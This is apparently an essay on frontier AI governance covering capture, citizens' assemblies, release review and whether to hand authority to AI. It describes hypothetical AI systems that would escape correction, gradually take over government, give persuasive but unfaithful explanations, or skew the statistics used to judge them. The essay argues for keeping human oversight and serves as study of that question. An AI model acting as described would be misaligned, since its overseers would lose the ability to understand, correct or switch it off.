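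But the waiting period would hurt the leading developers most. By Raschka's measure, the best open model trailed the best closed one by 93 days in early December, so a 90-day wait could erase most of a leader's advantage over rivals not subject to American law. A company trying to protect its position would probably have asked for a different rule. A separate objection is that the rule may be unwise if those rivals are reckless.

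The charge of capture also applies at least as well to the alternatives. Under the accord and the Standards Authority, the companies write the rules, pay for the checks and decide what happens when a company fails one. Anyone worried about capture should want public money for the standards, limits on staff moving between the regulator and the laboratories, and a way for outsiders to sue when the regulator does nothing. Kornbluh proposes letting citizens sue, as American environmental laws do.

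### A citizens' assembly as a witness

Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, start from a problem that no national law can solve. American companies are racing each other, and the United States is racing China. The main argument against binding rules at home is "If we slow down, China wins," so the race with China helps keep the race among American companies unregulated.

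Landemore, a political theorist, and Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, think such races are closer to a stag hunt than to a prisoner's dilemma, which is how many people see them. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In Rousseau's parable of the stag hunt, hunters who stay together catch a stag and eat for days. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, and then the stag escapes. All the hunters prefer the stag, but each may chase a hare for fear that somebody else will.

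Some made-up numbers show what the argument depends on. Each cell gives the value of the outcome to the first laboratory.

| | The rival slows down | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The first laboratory slows down | 4 | 0 |
| The first laboratory races | 3 | 2 |

If the first laboratory thinks its rival will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Slowing down is better when *p* is above two-thirds. Getting the laboratory to slow down therefore doesn't require force, but it does require someone to make the laboratory fairly confident that its rival will slow down too.

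Suppose that a lead is worth 5 instead of 3. Racing then beats slowing down whatever the rival does, so confidence that the rival will slow down no longer helps. Landemore and Tang exclude this case by assuming that a shared slowdown is worth more than a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader, and their argument depends on that assumption. A government that doubts the danger, or believes that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest, would give a lead the higher value. Getting that government to slow down would require a penalty for racing, which an assembly cannot impose.

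If they are right about the game, rivals need verification and a witness that all of them trust. Evaluators inside the laboratories could provide some of the verification. But the laboratories hire these evaluators and choose the risk thresholds, so the Chinese government has little reason to trust a favourable report on Anthropic. Landemore and Tang propose that the witness be a global citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both the laboratories and national governments.

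Selection by lot makes the members hard to bribe in advance, because nobody knows who they will be. Tang describes one precedent for doing it quickly. In 2024, to deal with fraudulent AI-generated advertisements, organisers in Taiwan texted 200,000 random numbers to ask for ideas, then chose 447 people who matched the population. The participants talked in tables of ten, and an idea went forward only if its author persuaded the other nine. Choosing a sample of the whole world is much harder, and somebody would have to settle the boundary problem first. Members from countries that punish dissent may also not feel free to contradict their governments, which would make the assembly's testimony less credible exactly where it needs to be believed.

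The assembly's members could not inspect a data centre themselves and would have to rely on specialists, so the assembly would add credibility to an inspection rather than replace it. It could help by choosing the inspectors and questioning them in public. But some evidence would be too dangerous to share with hundreds of people, and members who certified a conclusion without seeing that evidence would be endorsing somebody else's judgement.

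### Speed and enforcement

Landemore's main concern in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, published a month earlier, was speed. Landemore proposed starting with a consultation run by AI models, because ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI each reach around a billion people. This could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months. People would then test the draft in an online deliberation, and local and national assemblies would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft.

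The fast stage depends on the companies that the process is meant to restrain. Their models would summarise what people said, and Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist in which the models' answers often reflected more extreme values than those of the average person in 88 countries. Having several models debate would leave a record that critics could check, but a few laboratories would still control all of them. Landemore relies on the slower human stages to correct this, and wants the United Nations to ensure that the companies do not own the result.

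No court could enforce the constitution. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which gained weight over decades as governments and campaigners cited it, and admits that many signatories break the Declaration daily. Countries that refused to take part might lose access to joint safety research or to supplies of chips. Governments and companies would have to apply that pressure, which would be real, but those with the most chips are themselves competing to develop powerful models. Companies also replace their models every few months, so decades would be a long time to wait for the rules to gain influence.

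Other proposals would give citizens binding power over a particular company. In 2024 Democracy Without Borders published a proposal by Landemore and the philosopher John Tasioulas to replace or supplement OpenAI's appointed board with a global citizens' assembly. OpenAI's board can reverse the chief executive's decision to release a model, so an assembly that replaced the board could too. The assembly would depend on OpenAI's staff for information, and the company could try to take back its power unless a law prevented this.

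Ugur Aytac has proposed Citizen Boards of Governance, whose randomly chosen members would have authority over the algorithms of large platforms. This would take power from companies without giving it to governments, which matters if an administration is already using AI policy against a company it dislikes. Aytac designed the boards for social media platforms, which can correct a bad ranking rule later. A board for AI developers would have to decide before a model's weights are released, because the release can't be undone, and it would need its own expert staff and access to the company's test results. A company might still influence its board by choosing which results to present first.

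Kevin Frazier's proposed People's AI Constitution Council would deal with the rules that models follow. Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026, and Landemore complains that a small internal team wrote it with a handful of outside experts. A public council would address that complaint, but its text would bind Anthropic only if a contract or law required the company to train on it. Developers would also still decide whether to release a model.

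The table applies the four conditions to the main arrangements, and adds whether each could stop a release.

| Arrangement | Statute sets goals | Published reasons | Court review | Legislature can amend or revoke | Can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal review under the June order | No | No | Very limited | Yes, by passing a law | In practice, according to its critics |
| White House accord | No | Not required | No | No, but companies can abandon it | No |
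| Standards Authority, as planned | No | Not settled | Limited | No | Not settled |
| The three state laws | Yes | Companies publish frameworks | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, slowly | Yes, in the EU |
| Amodei's plan, if enacted | Yes | Depends on the drafting | Yes | Yes | It could block the training |
| Landemore and Tang's assembly | No | Probably | No | No | No |
| A citizen board for a developer | Only if a law creates it | Depends on its rules | Only if a law provides it | Only if a law creates it | Yes |

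### Releasing a model that could help attackers

Suppose a laboratory finishes a model that writes excellent software. In tests, the model also breaks into a simulated hospital network in four attempts out of ten, while the best model already on sale succeeds in one out of ten. The laboratory wants to release it in a month.

Under self-regulation, the chief executive decides whether and how to release the model. The company's own testers supply most of the information, an outside assessor checks some of it against the Standards Authority's rules, and a committee of the board reads the report. The process could take two or three weeks. The executive may well choose sensibly, perhaps by limiting the hacking abilities to vetted defenders, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done. But if a rival is about to launch, the executive can still put the model on sale even after the assessor refuses a certificate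 or complains publicly.

Officials at an agency with powers like those in the Beyer–Jacobs bill decide whether the company can release the model. Government-assigned testers get the full model for 30 days, the period Hassabis suggested. They repeat the hospital test, try to remove the safeguards and compare the results with published hazard levels. The agency then allows the release, allows it with limits or forbids it, and publishes a summary that leaves out the methods of attack. The company can ask a court to overturn a refusal, and if the law lets citizens sue, a group of hospitals can challenge an approval.

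Much depends on what happens if the agency has not finished testing by day 30. If the company may then launch, an agency with too few testers will let dangerous models through without approving them. If the company must wait, the same shortage becomes a ban that nobody voted for, and an administration could punish a developer by delaying its review. The better rule is probably a short extension followed by a limited release to vetted users. Congress should choose the rule in advance, before anyone knows which company it will help.

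An assembly could not do this job in a month. Finding the members and explaining what a simulated network is would take most of that time, and the members would learn about the model from the same testers as the agency does. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* reaches a similar conclusion. Assemblies are well suited to working out what a society values and how much risk it will accept, which does not usually require diagnosing an urgent technical incident.

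So the assembly should meet a year earlier. Its members could hear from nurses, security engineers and people who want better software, then decide how much extra danger to hospitals is acceptable and how long defenders should have a model before everyone else does. If they recommended 90 days, the agency would apply that period to the laboratory's model and would not have to decide for itself what the public will tolerate. The statute could give the recommendation some force by requiring the agency to follow it or publish its reasons for refusing, and a court could check that it had done one or the other.

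The assembly could also settle in advance what counts as an emergency. Stock exchanges stop trading when prices fall by a set amount, a rule that, as Rosenbacke and colleagues put it, someone wrote when everyone was calm. Similarly, a rule could require the agency to suspend the model within hours if criminals used it to shut down a hospital. Suspension works only while the laboratory hosts the model. If the laboratory wanted to publish the weights instead, the agency would have to demand much stronger evidence before day 30, because it could not suspend the model once the weights were public on day 31.

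## Whether AI systems themselves should be given authority

An agency that reviews frontier models will probably use AI to test them, and the same AI could recommend which ones to release. If its recommendations turned out better than the officials' own, the officials would have trouble explaining why they should still decide. If those who know most should decide, the AI would then have a stronger claim than the laboratories, the NSA or the voters.

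### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, executives at the leading AI companies argued publicly about how much authority people should give AI. Mills (2026) reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The report relied on unnamed people familiar with the company's internal discussions. It also cited a slide from several years earlier that described Anthropic's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". These accounts are weak evidence of company policy, and a spokesperson replied that Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

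In a February interview with The New York Times, Dario Amodei said "we really want to turn it over" to AI when lives or safety depend on a decision. He has also said that people will want to stay in charge of many decisions even if that makes the decisions worse. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* describes one possible economy in which AI systems would distribute resources according to what they thought made sense to reward in people.

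Executives at rival companies defended human control. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Sam Altman said that curing cancer would be "a terrible sales pitch" for AI if people had to give up all control over the future.

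Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in a Harvard lecture against letting AI sideline humans. He adapted the lecture as an essay, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), which includes a note that the views are his own. He believes the industry has largely accepted that AI will surpass people and take increasing control of governments and companies. He said insiders accept this because they think it is inevitable, not because they think it is good. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying, "I reject the forfeiture of human primacy."

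As evidence, Ball says that if believers in this future had heard five or ten years ago what AI can do today, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This suggests they were wrong about the speed of the change, but they could still be right about where it leads. Ball admits he may be mistaken, and says that if companies run by AI begin to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" may have to be abandoned.

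Amodei answered on 25 November that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea", but considered letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, a separate matter, on which his view was "mixed". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he expected such automation to save many lives but thought some uses might have to slow down or stop to protect jobs. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him about the slogans, according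 to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

The Straits Times points out that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks. Most of them are compatible with his denial that he supports a handover to AI, since an AI that brakes a car in an emergency is completing a task rather than governing. The economy in his 2024 essay is harder to reconcile with the denial, because AI would decide who gets what, which is a large part of governing. But he was describing a possibility, not recommending it. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) still thinks it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and says other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit.

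Building the next AI model is engineering work, but it is also a way of governing, because whoever does it shapes a system that millions of people will depend on. Anthropic reported in the filing for its stock market listing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September. Amodei wrote that "we may want limits" on AI that improves itself, but did not say where to set them.

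In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks most of these companies know that a handover is deeply unwanted but have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative that is not at least as bad: not building superintelligent AI. A company that intends to build it anyway, and promises that people will stay in charge, should be able to explain how it will keep that promise.

### Cars, hospital beds and incomes

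The argument for handing over decisions is simple:

1. In some areas, an AI system will reliably make better decisions than people do.
2. Bad decisions in those areas cost lives.
3. People who insist on deciding for themselves will therefore cause deaths that the AI would have prevented.
4. So they should let the AI decide.

Supporters of giving AI systems authority usually start with self-driving cars. Suppose human drivers in one country kill 1,000 people a year, and AI drivers covering the same distance would kill 200. Keeping the human drivers would mean 800 more deaths a year. Anyone can count the deaths without understanding the software, and the government can take the cars off the road if the number rises. Almost everyone agrees that fewer deaths are better. But if the AI drivers killed more cyclists than human drivers did, somebody would still have to decide whether it is acceptable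 to make passengers safer when more cyclists die as a result.

Medicine has some equally clear cases. Research has found that AI systems can diagnose some conditions better than many doctors, and a laboratory test can often show who was right. Triage, or deciding whom to treat first, is different. Suppose a hospital has one intensive care bed and three patients who need it, and its AI predicts their chances perfectly.

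| Patient | Chance of survival with the bed | Chance without it | Further years of life after surviving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retired teacher, 75 | 90% | 30% | 8 |
| Bus driver, 55 | 25% | 5% | 25 |
| Student, 30 | 60% | 20% | 50 |

The predictions here are already perfect, so better ones cannot settle which patient the hospital should choose. If it wants to save the most lives, it should choose the teacher, whose chance of survival rises by 60 percentage points. If it wants to save the most years of life, it should choose the student, who gains 0.4 × 50 = 20 years on average, compared with 5 for the driver and 4.8 for the teacher. If it treats the patient in most danger first, it should choose the driver.

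Distributing income involves even more disagreement about values. Suppose one policy produces an average income of $60,000 but leaves the poorest tenth with $10,000 each, while another produces an average of $50,000 and leaves the poorest tenth with $20,000 each. An AI might forecast both results exactly, but no fact about the economy makes one of them the correct choice. Nobody can test whether the AI makes better decisions about income than a parliament does until someone has chosen a standard for judging those decisions.

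Amodei allows in his essay that the AI's choices could be "derived from human values". But people's values conflict, so the system would need a rule for combining them, and choosing that rule is also a political decision. A more modest arrangement would leave such decisions to the public or its representatives. They could decide that hospitals should save the most lives, and an AI could then work out which patient to admit. If voters later preferred to save the most years, they could change the rule without having to improve the AI.

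People may also have reasons to keep doing work that AI does better. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪否认主张把自由意志交给AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of Amodei's post, reports that he thought people might want to take part so that they continue to understand and control important matters. This is a weak reason to let people drive if they are more likely than AI to kill a pedestrian, but a strong reason for citizens to keep debating taxes.

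### Rulers whom nobody can understand

If an AI allocates hospital beds, voters can judge it by its results. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers what would happen if they could not judge an AI this way. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of rulers and ruled. John Rawls thought that political power must be justified by reasons citizens can assess. For Pettit, citizens must be able to recognise arbitrary interference before they can challenge it. On Joseph Raz's less demanding account, an authority can be legitimate if obeying it helps people do what they already have reason to do, so they need to judge only its record, not its reasoning. But a system that greatly outperformed them could influence the statistics they used to judge it.

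Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend, is an example of the first because its developer kept the method a trade secret. Publishing the method would have solved much of the problem. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider the program's predictions when sentencing, but required warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. Later research found that it did no better than untrained volunteers with very little information, so judges had little reason to defer to it. If a superintelligent system's reasoning were too complex for people to follow, publishing it would not help.

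Existing institutions can manage smaller gaps in expertise. Few legislators could run a central bank, but with help from staff economists they can check whether it is meeting its inflation target, question its leaders and replace them. If the leaders explain their decisions badly, legislators can still check the bank's results and replace the leaders. Rost's most original point is that these safeguards would fail together under a superintelligent system, because they all depend on people's ability to evaluate the system.

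If three independent safeguards each miss 30% of serious abuses, all three miss only 2.7% of them (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). But if the safeguards all rely on the same people's understanding of the system, they may miss the same abuses, and the figure could be as high as 30%.

Rost then imagines a superintelligent system with a narrow job, such as checking compliance with treaties. The system tries to do the job properly, people have the legal power to override it, and its authority expires unless they renew it. Rost applies six tests and argues that the system would fail the first four in the table no matter how it was built.

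| Test | What people would need to be able to do | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Assess the reasons for its decisions | New political theory |
| Non-domination | Challenge its decisions effectively | New political theory |
| Limited scope | Keep it to the jobs that need it | Better institutions |
| Resilience | Cope if it fails or they shut it down | Better institutions |
| Accountability | Question it and impose consequences | Better technology |
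| Corrigibility | Correct it or switch it off | Perhaps better technology |

An obvious objection is that a ruler people cannot understand is bound to fail tests that require them to understand it. Rost replies that the tests are not rigged, because they give mixed results for existing institutions. This is only a partial answer. Someone who cares mainly about outcomes could accept every failure in the table and still prefer a machine that ended war and cured most diseases. They would still have to explain how anyone could tell whether the machine was still behaving well.

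Parents are also an exception to the claim that rulers and ruled have always had similar minds, since they have authority over small children who cannot follow their reasoning. But other adults can judge how parents behave, and the children grow up. Under a permanent superintelligent ruler, the whole public would be in the position of small children, with no one else able to step in and no prospect of learning to follow the ruler's reasoning.

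Rost suggests that several AI systems could check one another. This would reduce the risk of relying on one system, but the systems might make the same errors if a few laboratories had trained them on similar data. The public would also have to trust the systems doing the checking.

### Lessons from administrative law

Today's AI systems are much easier to evaluate than Rost's imaginary one, and people who work in AI governance already use them for research and drafting. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, compares delegating decisions to AI systems with delegating them to government agencies. Agencies also know more than the legislatures that create them, and may drift from their original purpose.

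American administrative law has tools for this problem. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be especially clear when it delegates major questions. Courts often cannot tell whether a technical decision is correct, but they can check whether the agency considered the evidence and gave its real reasons. Agencies must also let the public comment on new rules. Caputo would adapt these requirements for AI, and suggests that people might make or closely supervise certain decisions, such as those about critical risk thresholds and the military use of autonomous AI.

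One of Caputo's examples is red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. An AI might be better than people at deciding where a company's few testers should look, and a person could approve any large change. An AI might also propose when a model needs a full safety evaluation, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. An AI is better suited to deciding when to look for danger than to deciding how much danger the public must accept.

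The requirement to give real reasons is the hardest to transfer to AI systems, because an AI can write a persuasive explanation that does not describe how it reached its decision. Caputo hopes that research into the inner workings of models will eventually reveal more about their reasons than courts can learn about an official's. Rost is less optimistic about current methods, which can pick out individual features of a model but do not explain its decisions.

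Human approval can also become a formality. An official who receives 1,000 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than 30 seconds for each. The signature would make somebody legally responsible, but the AI would in effect be deciding. People would have more control if officials reviewed fewer, important decisions, with enough time and staff to investigate them, than if they signed everything.

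### Consent to authority that nobody can take back

A public could agree to let AI govern it. In *Handing over humanity*, Ruxandra Teslo (2026) quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who would rather let a godlike AI choose its own direction "for itself and for humanity" once people were satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo finds it hard to see how people could ever determine this, or what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

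Suppose every adult in the world could vote on Alexander's proposal, and 80% voted yes. Amodei's principles would then conflict, because the vote might be legitimate and still end self-determination. He wants AI to answer to legitimate democratic processes, but he also wrote that people should never trade away legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security.

Mill faced a similar problem with people who sell themselves into slavery. He thought society should not enforce such a contract, because someone who permanently gives up their freedom destroys what makes their choices worth respecting. Critics can call this paternalistic, since it overrides an adult's decision about their own life, and they could say the same of forbidding the 80% to choose an AI ruler.

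Permanent rule by AI can be opposed without trying to protect the 80% from themselves, because it would also bind the other 20% and everyone born later. Forty years after the vote, nobody under 58 would have been old enough to take part in it. Ordinary elections also bind the losers and the young, but the chance to vote again in a few years makes losing tolerable, and permanent rule by AI would remove that chance.

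Consent also has to be informed and reasonably free. Voters would know how the AI had behaved while people could still switch it off, but not how it would behave once they couldn't. They might also feel they had no choice. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that people who refuse to defer to AI will find it increasingly hard to compete. Amodei has similarly argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. These pressures may be real, but consent is weak when people give it because every alternative has become unbearable. Ball's insiders, who expect a handover without wanting one, have not consented to it.

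Voters may never be asked whether AI systems should have authority. *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could lose control of their civilisation without any AI seizing it. As *Human empowerment in an AI society* explains, they might hand over power little by little until the economy, the state and culture no longer depended much on human participation. Rost describes how this could happen lawfully. A legislature sees an AI do one job well, gives it another, and continues until little is left for people to decide. Voters might approve of each step without approving of the overall transfer of power.

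A legal right to take power back from an AI system would not be enough to keep control of it. Suppose a country lets an AI run its benefits system, under a law that says the arrangement lapses unless parliament renews it every five years. After fifteen years, the civil servants who knew how to calculate a pension have retired and nobody has been trained to replace them. Parliament could end the arrangement, but pensioners would go unpaid the following month, so it would probably renew it. To keep control, the country would have to go on training people to run the benefits system, and sometimes switch the AI off to check that they could.
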